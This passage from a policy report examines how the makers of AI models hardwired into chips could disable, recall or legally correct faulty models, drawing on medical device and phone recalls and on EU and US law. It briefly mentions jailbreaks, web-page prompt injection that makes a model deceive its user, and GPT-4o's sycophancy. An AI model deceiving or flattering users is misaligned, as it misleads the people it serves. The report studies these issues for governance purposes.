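Chipmakers have opposed mandatory switches in ordinary AI chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia called a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts functions such as remote wiping on phones, because they are optional software that the user controls. It also supports diagnostics and bug reports with the user's consent.

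Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip for Chinese data centres, and that Nvidia denied it existed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* interprets the company's concern as fear of losing foreign customers' trust. But the argument about permanence is good. Petrie concedes that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate use, and nobody could patch a faulty switch in a hardwired chip.

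Nvidia distinguishes between switches that users control and switches that others control, which suggests a compromise. A hospital could hold the key for its own devices and stop all of them at once, without depending on the maker. This would not stop an owner who wants to misuse the model.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act has moved away from kill switches. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Representative Bill Foster first wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says a later version required location tracking and ordered the government to assess whether chips needed stronger mechanisms, such as a kill switch. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI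 chip location tracking gains industry support*. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act aims to find smuggled chips. The text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the government up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. Periodic inspections would count, and so would a signal from the chip. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a check shows roughly where a connected chip is, but not what its model writes.

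The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering chip bills, including one on location trackers, and might add them to the annual defence bill. The act may not cover hardwired consumer products anyway. An earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which run AI close to the user, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

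A separate bill would require kill switches for models rather than chips. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a full shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The small Llama in the HC1 probably cost far less than $100 million to train. The bill could well cover a frontier model like the one Taalas planned for its next chip, but a company that had sold such a model in devices could obey a shutdown order only if it had built in a switch.

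### Which products can stop safely

If a faulty model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, switching it off removes 9,999 other answers for each dangerous one it prevents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the dangerous answer would be and what the owner could use instead.

| Product | What remains when the model stops | Suitable switch |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | A toy, perhaps with recorded phrases | Expiring licence |
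| Heating controller | An ordinary thermostat | Expiring licence |
| Voice assistant in a car | The buttons on the dashboard | Expiring licence that takes effect only when the car is parked |
| Summaries of patients' readings in a hospital | The readings themselves and the usual alarms | Stop command under the hospital's control |
| Speech aid for someone who can't talk | A board of fixed phrases, much slower to use | None that acts automatically; a warning, then a replacement |
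| Medical advice in a place with no network | A printed guide | None that acts automatically |

The simpler function has to run on something other than the chip with the switch, so that a thermostat, for example, can still turn on the boiler when the model is off. This fallback also has to stay in working order, and people have to remember how to use it, which is difficult if they need it once in five years. Nurses who have read only summaries for years may be slow to interpret the raw readings. The maker can check much of this before the first sale by giving trial users the product for a week with its licence expired.

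## Would a recall work?

Switching off a faulty model stops the harm but leaves owners with a product that no longer does what they paid for. In a recall, the maker corrects the product, replaces it or refunds the price. No maker appears to have recalled a hardwired language model yet, so the evidence on how owners would respond is indirect and comes from recalls of medical devices, phones, cars and household goods. The figures for making new chips are for hardwired designs, but they are one company's claims and one research team's estimates.

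### How a recall runs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the recall procedure for medical devices in *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. Makers start almost all of these recalls voluntarily, although the FDA can legally order one.

The maker first has to decide that a defect exists. The FDA then considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, who is most at risk, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It puts the recall in Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults that are unlikely to harm anyone.

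It is harder to decide whether a language model is defective than whether a pump is. A chip whose model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses is working exactly as manufactured, and its owner may never see the failure. The maker has to choose a failure rate to treat as a defect, preferably before the first sale. Otherwise it may be tempted to replace chips only for customers who can show that they need a better one, as Intel first did with the Pentium.

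Next, the maker has to trace the products. The FDA advises makers to mark products with batch codes and to keep distribution records for longer than the product's expected life. Batch codes often let a maker recall only the units from one bad production run, but they help less with a hardwired model because a fault in the weights affects every chip with those weights. The chipmaker may also not know who the owners are if it sold the chips to a toy company that sold the toys through shops. The recall plan has to state how far down this chain the recall will go.

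The maker then notifies everyone at that level. The FDA wants recall letters to be brief, identify the product by its model and serial or batch number, explain the hazard and give specific instructions. It discourages promotional material and anything else that might distract from the message. The letter should also give the recipient an easy way to reply, such as a prepaid postcard, and the maker should write again to anyone who doesn't respond.

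The remedy can be a correction, in which the maker deals with the product where it is, or a removal, in which it takes the product somewhere else. Sending a device a new adapter would be a correction, as would sending a technician to swap a card in a server. Corrections also include relabelling a product or monitoring the patients who use it. Having owners post a toy back to the factory would be a removal. The FDA explains in *What is a Medical Device Recall?* that owners don't always have to return a recalled product or even stop using it. A maker with no way to repair its model could therefore run a recall that consists mostly of warnings.

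Finally, the maker checks whether the recall is working. Depending on the hazard, it may contact everyone it notified, a sample as small as 2 percent, or nobody. It also reports to the FDA, usually every two to four weeks, on how many recipients have replied and how many products it has corrected or taken back. The FDA closes the recall once the maker has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the products have been dealt with. The maker does not have to account for every unit.

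### Abbott's pacemakers

In August 2017, Abbott began recalling pacemakers that someone nearby could interfere with by radio. A skilled attacker could change a pacemaker's settings or drain its battery by waking it repeatedly, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) puts the number of patients with an affected pacemaker at about 465,000.

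Abbott had new firmware ready, so nobody needed surgery to get the correction. The update took about three minutes but required an in-person visit to a health care provider (American Hospital Association, 2017). Staff held a wand over the implant while the firmware loaded, and the pacemaker ran in a basic back-up mode until the update finished. The update carried some risk, including a complete loss of function. CISA passed on advice that patients who depended on their pacemaker should consider having the update somewhere with emergency pacing equipment.

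Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that after two years, doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 devices, including implanted defibrillators with a similar problem. About 130 of the updates (0.032 percent) caused complications. Around 16 patients needed further surgery, some because an existing hardware fault had left their defibrillator stuck in back-up mode.

Yet these 406,000 updates had reached only about 25 percent of Abbott's active devices. A study cited in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* found that the same share of patients got the update at their next clinic visit. Many of the others may have had good reasons to decline. The FDA had told doctors to weigh the risks for each patient, and nobody knew of an attack on a real patient. Menon found that the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths connected to any of the 18 cybersecurity notices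 it issued between 2013 and January 2025.

The FDA nevertheless closed the recall. Its *Class 2 Device Recall Accent family of pacemakers* (2018), the official record for one of the affected models, gives the closing date as 8 July 2020, about ten months after Abbott's estimate of 25 percent. More patients may have had the update by then, but a closed recall doesn't mean that every device has the correction.

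The maker of a hardwired model could be in Abbott's position if its chip accepts adapters but the product has no network connection. Even if a good adapter were ready on the first day, most owners might never get it installed.

### Medtronic's insulin pumps

Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps had a similar fault. Someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and make it deliver too much insulin or none. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (June 2019), the FDA told patients that Medtronic could not update the pumps and that they should switch to a newer model.

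Medtronic had trouble finding the pumps' owners. Healio (2019) reported that Medtronic had identified 4,000 US patients who might be using the pumps and was asking distributors to help it find more. The FDA's record for a single model, *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020), lists 23,221 units. Many of those were probably no longer in use, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Medtronic evidently had no complete list of current users.

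Medtronic also offered owners less than the word "recall" suggests. In its first letter, *URGENT FIELD SAFETY NOTIFICATION*, it offered eligible people an upgrade or a lower-cost exchange, and recommended that they discuss a newer pump with their doctor. In January 2023 it sent another letter, *URGENT* (2023), and asked everyone to reply, including people who had answered the first. It now told owners that they did not have to replace their pumps, and listed ten precautions, such as keeping the pump within their control and not sharing its serial number. Medtronic discontinued the pumps in April 2023.

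The recall was still open in August 2026, more than seven years after it began, so some pumps had been neither corrected nor removed. Like Abbott's, it was a Class II recall. Medtronic said in 2023 that it had no confirmed reports of anyone tampering with a pump.

In a related recall of the pumps' remote controllers, Medtronic at first notified only people whose pumps were under warranty, according to its *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*. It later extended the notice to everyone it believed might still be using one. A fault that takes years to surface will mostly affect products out of warranty, so a maker that relies on its warranty list will miss many of the people it needs to reach.

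Precautions work better for a pump than they would for a hardwired model, because a pump's owner wants to keep strangers out and can follow a list of instructions. The maker of a talking toy could warn parents not to leave a child alone with it, but a warning would not stop an owner who wants dangerous answers from seeking them.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Three recent studies cover recalls of medical devices that use AI. Most of these devices analyse medical images and few, if any, contain a language model, but their recalls show how long it can take for faults in a trained model to appear and be corrected.

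*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. When the study ended, 59 percent of the recalls were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The most common reason for a recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

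*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalled devices took about three years or more. If a fault in a hardwired product took 458 days to be found and its maker sold 50,000 units a month, about 750,000 would be in use before the recall began.

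The makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of the software-only devices. This doesn't prove that the combined devices had worse models, because hardware has faults of its own and the maker of a purely software product can often correct it with a routine update. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study missed any updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls.

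*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 42 percent of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices to software design, compared with 7 percent of recalls of other devices. Makers were still investigating the cause of another 23 percent of the AI-enabled device recalls. Software faults are normally cheap to correct, but in a hardwired model the equivalent fault would be in the chip, which cannot be patched.

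Devices with better evidence were recalled less often. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 2.6 percent for devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8 percent for those without one. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall. Neither result proves that testing prevented recalls, because careful companies may both do more studies and build better products, but testing is cheap compared with replacing chips.

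### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung came much closer than Abbott or Medtronic to dealing with every unit. It began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and within weeks some of the batteries caught fire. Samsung offered replacements with batteries from a different supplier, but some of those caught fire too. In October it stopped making the phone, and the US recall grew to cover all 1.9 million sold in the country.

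By early December, US owners had returned more than 93 percent of the phones. Samsung then announced a software update that would stop the remaining phones from charging. Verizon, one of the largest US mobile networks, at first refused to distribute the update because it could leave some customers unable to call for help in an emergency, but sent it out in January.

Samsung had several advantages that the maker of a hardwired toy would lack. A burning phone is an obvious danger, and airlines had banned the Note 7. The phone was expensive enough to be worth returning for a refund, and carriers knew who their customers were. Samsung could also reach nearly every phone with an update, since a phone is of little use without a network connection.

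Samsung was in a hurry and sent owners replacements that had their own fault. A maker that corrected a hardwired model by making new chips, but cut short the testing of the retrained model, might likewise have to recall the replacements.

### How many owners respond

The Note 7 recall was exceptional. US government figures have generally shown that between two-thirds and three-quarters of recalled vehicles are repaired after about 18 months. Those recalls benefit from registration records, which let the maker identify each car's owner, and from dealers who can do the repair.

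Recall completion is far lower for ordinary household goods. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the overall correction rate for recalled products at about 65 percent, but the rate for products already in consumers' hands was only about 6 percent. The overall rate is higher because it includes unsold stock, which makers and shops can easily withdraw. The 6 percent figure is the important one for a maker of hardwired devices, since unsold devices aren't harming anybody.

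A recall of a cheap talking toy would probably work about as badly as recalls of other household goods. Some owners may have thrown the toy away or given it to another family, and those who still have it must decide whether a repair is worth a trip to the post office. A recall of hardwired cards in data centres would work much better, because the maker has a contract with the operator and the operator has staff to swap the cards.

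### Making and fitting new chips

For now, a recall of hardwired chips would mostly involve data centres. The HC1 card uses about 200 watts, Bajic told The Next Platform. That is far too much for a toy or a phone. An operator could pull the card out of its server and plug in another. A consumer product would need a smaller, cooler chip, probably soldered to a circuit board that the maker would have to replace as a whole.

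Taalas's two months from final weights to working cards is fast for chip production, but the maker must first understand the fault, retrain the model, compress it and test the compressed version. That work could easily take longer than the production itself. The maker also needs enough factory capacity. A standard 300-millimetre wafer, the disc on which a foundry makes chips, has room for about 60 chips the size of the HC1, so a million replacements would take more than 16,000 wafers, even if every chip worked.

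Taalas has said little about cost. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as getting customised chips for it "in reasonable volumes". At that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. The ratio can't hold for every model, though, because photomasks cost the same no matter how little the developer spent on training.

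Liu and colleagues give more detailed estimates for the HNLPU, their 16-chip design for a model with about 120 billion weights. They estimate that the first production would cost $184 million and a re-spin that changes only the weights would cost $44.3 million. The re-spin is cheaper because 60 of the 70 photomask layers stay the same and most of the design work is already done. Of the $44.3 million, $36.9 million is for new photomasks and $7.4 million is for making, testing and packaging the chips.

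These figures assume that only one HNLPU system exists, so they describe an operator upgrading its own machine rather than a mass recall. They can still be used to estimate roughly what a recall would cost. Dividing the photomask cost equally among the 16 chips gives about $2.3 million per chip. A model with eight billion weights would fill roughly one such chip, so new photomasks for a million devices would cost about $2.30 per device.

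In a mass recall, most of the money would therefore go on costs that Liu and colleagues had no reason to include, such as the extra chips, postage, labour, customer support and the disposal of old units. If shipping a device both ways and fitting a new board cost $30, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 600,000 owners responded, the maker would spend $18 million. That is nearly eight times the cost of the photomasks, and it excludes the replacement chips.

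A maker can lower these costs by putting the chip on a small module that the owner can swap like a memory card. The maker can then mail a replacement module, and the owner doesn't have to send back the whole device. But the owner can just as easily put the old module back, so this approach suits faults that owners want corrected.

The returned chips have little value. Samsung refurbished some of the Note 7s and sold them with smaller batteries, but nobody can refurbish a hardwired model. The maker might be able to reuse the chips in its own servers, behind strong filters. Otherwise it should destroy them so that the model doesn't reappear in second-hand products.

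### Measuring what a recall achieves

One way to compare remedies is to add up how long the faulty devices stay in use after the maker discovers the fault. Suppose there are N devices, each with L months of life left. The maker needs d months to prepare a remedy and then delivers it at a steady rate over T months, eventually reaching a share c of the devices. The devices it reaches run with the fault for d + T/2 months on average, and the others run with it for all L months. The total exposure, in device-months, is

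E = N[(1 − c)L + c(d + T/2)] = N[L − c(L − d − T/2)].

The table applies this to an illustrative product with a million devices and 36 months of life left. The first three rows use assumed shares. The other rows use rates from real recalls, with assumed delays where the remedy is a replacement.

| Remedy | Share fixed | Delay (months) | Rollout (months) | Exposure (million device-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
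| None | 0% | – | – | 36 |
| Recall with new chips (assumed) | 60% | 2 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Update over a network (assumed) | 90% | 0 | 1 | 4.05 |
| Update in person, at Abbott's rate | 25% | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| New chips, at the household-goods rate | 6% | 2 | 12 | 34.3 |
| New chips, at a typical vehicle rate | 70% | 2 | 18 | 18.5 |
| Refund, at the Note 7's US rate | 93% | 0 | 3 | 3.9 |

If each device is used ten times a day and the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, every million device-months produces about 30,000 dangerous answers. The total would be about 1.1 million if the maker did nothing, 576,000 with the assumed recall and about 120,000 with the network update. At the household-goods rate, a recall would still leave more than a million, so the maker would have paid for new photomasks but prevented few of the dangerous answers.

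The share of owners who respond matters more than the speed of production. In the assumed recall, each extra month of delay adds 0.6 million device-months of exposure, while persuading another 10 percent of owners to take part removes 2.8 million. The maker could therefore spend more than four extra months testing the new model and still reduce exposure, if the testing persuaded another 10 percent of owners to take part. If preparing the new chips took eight months rather than two, which seems more realistic, exposure would rise from 19.2 million to 22.8 million device-months.

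Most of the exposure in the assumed recall, 14.4 of the 19.2 million device-months, comes from the 40 percent of devices that never get a new chip. Their share would be larger if the products had more years of use left. With ten years left, they would account for 48 million of the 52.8 million device-months that the recall would leave.

A refund does well in the table partly because the maker can offer it on the first day, without waiting for new chips. If a product can stop safely, the maker could also combine a recall with a way to switch devices off. If every device ran on a 30-day licence, the maker could stop renewing licences and limit the exposure to about one million device-months. Owners would then have a good reason to answer the recall letter, because their devices would no longer work.

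The formula counts every device-month equally, so it probably overstates the benefit of recalls. Parents who read a recall notice and return a toy were likely already supervising its use. An owner who uses a hardwired model to get dangerous answers will ignore the notice, and may buy more of the recalled chips second-hand. A recall can therefore greatly reduce accidental harm but do very little to prevent deliberate misuse.

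## What does the law require of an AI product that cannot be updated?

Most recalls are voluntary, but a growing number of laws require makers to correct dangerous digital products, and some specifically require updates. None of these laws mentions AI models hardwired into chips, and no court or regulator appears to have applied one to such a chip. The legal texts set out makers' general duties, but how those duties would apply to hardwired models is a matter of interpretation.

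Most of the European rules are new, and the EU postponed some of them in 2026. The table shows how the main rules stood on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| US section 524B, on patches for medical devices | Since March 2023 |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
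| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

### The duty to provide security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The Act would not cover a talking toy with a hardwired model and no data port, but it would apply if the maker added a USB port so that parents could install a new filter.

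Makers must design their products so that security updates can address vulnerabilities. Where applicable, updates should install automatically unless the user opts out. However, a maker can treat a requirement of the Act as inapplicable by justifying this in the technical documentation. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, a requirement may be incompatible with the nature of a product, for example when the product has to follow an older interoperability standard. The maker must then reduce the risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

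A chipmaker could argue that its product already complies, because updates to its filter, adapters and standing instructions can stop attacks without changing the weights. The Act doesn't require every component to be rewritable. The chipmaker could also argue that permanent weights are part of the product's nature, but this seems weaker for a chatbot, because the maker chose hardwiring for its speed and could have sold a similar product with ordinary memory. In the recital's example, by contrast, the maker has little choice because of an outside standard.

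Even a maker excused from the design requirement must handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout the support period, including those in chips it bought from another company. If a product doesn't meet the requirements, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The support period must last at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. It must be longer for products with a longer life, and the recitals give microprocessors as an example. The maker has to tell buyers the month and year support will end. A maker that expects a hardwired appliance to last ten years must therefore commit to ten years of dealing with vulnerabilities in a model it can't change.

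The maker would still have that commitment after launching a better chip. A software maker may stop correcting an old version once its users can move to the latest one for free and without buying new hardware, but a new hardwired model always needs new hardware. The Act also exempts spare parts only if they are identical to the parts they replace. A replacement chip with corrected weights is deliberately different, so the maker would probably have to show that the new chip itself meets the requirements.

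### Whether an unsafe answer is a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Its definition of a cyber threat comes from a 2019 EU law and includes any potential event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. These definitions should probably be read narrowly, because the Act leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other product laws. A literal reading might cover almost any bad answer from a model. Under the Act, makers of high-risk AI systems should also consider attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change a system's behaviour, including adversarial attacks. The test therefore seems to be whether someone is attacking the product.

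| What happens | Is it a vulnerability? | Must the maker report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong medicine dose in reply to an ordinary question | Probably not | No |
| An owner jailbreaks their own device | Possibly | No, because the owner permitted it |
| A researcher finds a jailbreak and tells the maker | Possibly | No, unless a malicious actor also exploits it |
| Instructions hidden in a web page make the model deceive its user | Probably | Yes, if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor did this |

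On this reading, OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-4o's sycophancy under the Act, although the fault affected hundreds of millions of people.

When a maker learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users. These duties cover products sold before the reporting rules took effect, so they would already apply to a connected product with a hardwired model. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so it never comes due if the maker finds no such measure for a fault in the weights.

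### Recalls under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers harmful answers that involve no attacker, but its duty to correct them applies only to high-risk systems. These systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment. The second is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when the product needs approval from an independent body, as many medical devices do.

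ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information* reproduces the main rule. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it brings back units that users already have. Article 20 therefore doesn't require a model to be patchable, but a provider that can't patch its model has fewer and more expensive ways to comply.

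The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table above. It also clarified an exemption that could be very useful to makers of hardwired models. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change. A company could sell its first hardwired diagnostic device in July 2028 and keep producing it for years without being subject to Article 20. Replacing a faulty model with a retrained one could count as a significant design change and bring the product under the full rules.

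The exemption thus gives makers a reason to leave a faulty model as it is. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change the system. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such exemption for old designs, because its requirements apply to each unit when the maker puts it on the market.

The rules for medical devices could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, according to the proposed wording reproduced by CPME (2026), an association of European doctors. Article 20 does not apply directly to products in Section B. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The amendments also require the Commission to specify, by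 August 2027, where existing product laws give equal protection and can replace some of the AI Act's duties, potentially including Article 20.

One duty to correct AI systems is already in force. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale of systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must be able to correct reported misuse as well as prevent it. The Llama model in Taalas's HC1 produces only text, so the ban matters mainly for future hardwired models that generate images or video. The recitals require only corrections that are reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the provider distributes it. It is unclear whether this would excuse a chip with no rewritable safeguards.

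### Powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

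The model in the HC1 probably counts as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough threshold of 10²³ operations of training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³.

The model's training compute is far below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and imposes stricter safety duties. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to meet the basic duties.

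The Commission's recall power applies to the model's provider, which is probably Meta rather than Taalas. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and compressing the weights uses far less. Meta could stop offering the model file, but it could not recall an HC1. To remove the chips from use, authorities would have to act against their maker or operator under the rules for AI systems or ordinary products.

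A developer that hardwired its own model and sold it as a complete assistant would be easier to regulate, because the Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office can order the withdrawal or recall of such a system. National authorities remain responsible for medical devices, toys and other products on the AI Act's list.

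### Who pays for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so someone injured because of a talking toy might have a claim against both the toy company and its chip supplier. If nobody can identify the maker, as happened with the plush toy, a shop that fails to name the maker or its own supplier within a month can be liable.

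According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker can be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from the lack of an update needed for safety and the product was still within the maker's control. A product is within the maker's control if the maker can supply updates for it.

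Under the rule, a maker that adds an updatable filter to a hardwired model keeps some control over the product, and could be liable years later for failing to update the filter. Sealing the whole product would leave the maker with no updates to supply, but this may not help much, because a fault in the weights was there on the day of sale. The maker would then have to show that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might work for a well-hidden backdoor, but would be difficult for jailbreaks, which have been widely known since 2023. A court might also decide that buyers can reasonably expect a product with a ten-year life to be correctable.

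### US rules for medical devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for makers of "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. When applying to the FDA for permission to sell a device, the maker must submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. The maker must also make patches available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

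Under the FDA's 2025 guidance, a device that normally works offline can still be a cyber device if it has a hardware connector, such as a USB port, that could link it to the internet. A port that lets a maker correct its product can therefore bring the product within the law, as it can under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Section 524B requires patches that address a vulnerability, but doesn't say they must change the faulty component. A new filter might therefore be enough if it reliably stopped an attack on a hardwired model. A wrong diagnosis with no attacker involved would come under the FDA's general rules on safety and recalls.

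#### Locked algorithms and planned changes

The FDA has long accepted locked algorithms, which it described in a 2019 discussion paper as algorithms that give the same result each time they receive the same input and don't change with use. Unless a locked algorithm is hardwired into a chip, its maker can still correct it and send out a new version, though a significant change may need another FDA review.

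A hardwired language model might not even count as locked unless its software always picks the highest-scoring token.

Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they involve. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

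A plan for a hardwired device could cover updates to its filter. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 legitimate clinical questions. The plan might allow monthly updates against new jailbreaks, as long as the filter blocks no more than 25 of those questions and still stops every jailbreak it stopped before. If an updated filter blocked 30, the maker would have to improve the update or ask the FDA to review it.

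The FDA can approve such a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A maker therefore can't get a doubtful hardwired model approved by promising to improve the filter later.

#### Does medical diagnosis suit a hardwired model?

Li suggests medical diagnosis as a use for the Immutable Tensor Architecture, and US rules favor this more than one might expect, because the FDA accepts locked algorithms and the maker can patch the software on the host computer. Li recommends connecting the chip through an M.2 slot, a standard socket inside PCs, so a technician could swap it. Li estimates that 10,000 chips, each holding a seven-billion-weight model, would cost $415 each, of which $250 is each chip's share of the one-off design and photomask costs. A hospital supplier could probably afford to replace chips at that price.

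The main legal difficulty is speed, because Section 524B requires patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. Software on the computer would have to deal with every urgent flaw until new chips arrived. If no filter could stop an attack, the maker might have to tell hospitals to stop using the device for months.

Medical use is also difficult because doctors' advice can change faster than the chips can be replaced. Li has not yet tested whether the design's 4-bit weights preserve accuracy on standard benchmarks or in diagnosis. A model that turns a patient's readings into a fixed-format summary would be a better candidate than one that answers any medical question, because its task changes less and ordinary software can check its output.

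### A standard for devices that cannot be updated

The most practical guidance on products that cannot be updated comes from ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices that connect to a network, such as cameras and smart speakers. It normally requires a secure way to install updates, but makes an exception for constrained devices, which have physical limits on processing, storage, communication or user interaction because of their intended use. One example it gives is a device with too little storage for software updates.

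If a constrained device can't be updated, the maker should publish the reason, the support period, and how and for how long it will replace the hardware. The owner should also be able to isolate the device from the network and replace the hardware. These provisions are recommendations, so a maker can depart from them and still conform to the standard.

A hardwired chip may not count as constrained in this sense, since its maker chose permanent weights for speed. But its buyers face the same problem as buyers of the device in the standard's example, and they have the same need to know about it before they buy.

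Isolation would help less with a language model than with a camera. Disconnecting an insecure camera keeps attackers away from it, but a model that gives dangerous answers still gives them offline. Hardware replacement is therefore the more important recommendation for hardwired models, and a socketed chip would make replacement much easier. Instead of isolating the whole product, the maker could let the owner disconnect the model from anything it controls, such as a door lock, while the rest of the product keeps working.

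### An offline diagnostic device

A hypothetical example is a tablet for clinics with no internet access, first sold in the EU and the United States in 2027. A nurse enters symptoms or loads a referral letter, and a model hardwired into the tablet's chip suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. The filter and standing instructions are in rewritable memory. The maker mails signed updates on USB sticks, and a technician can replace the chip.

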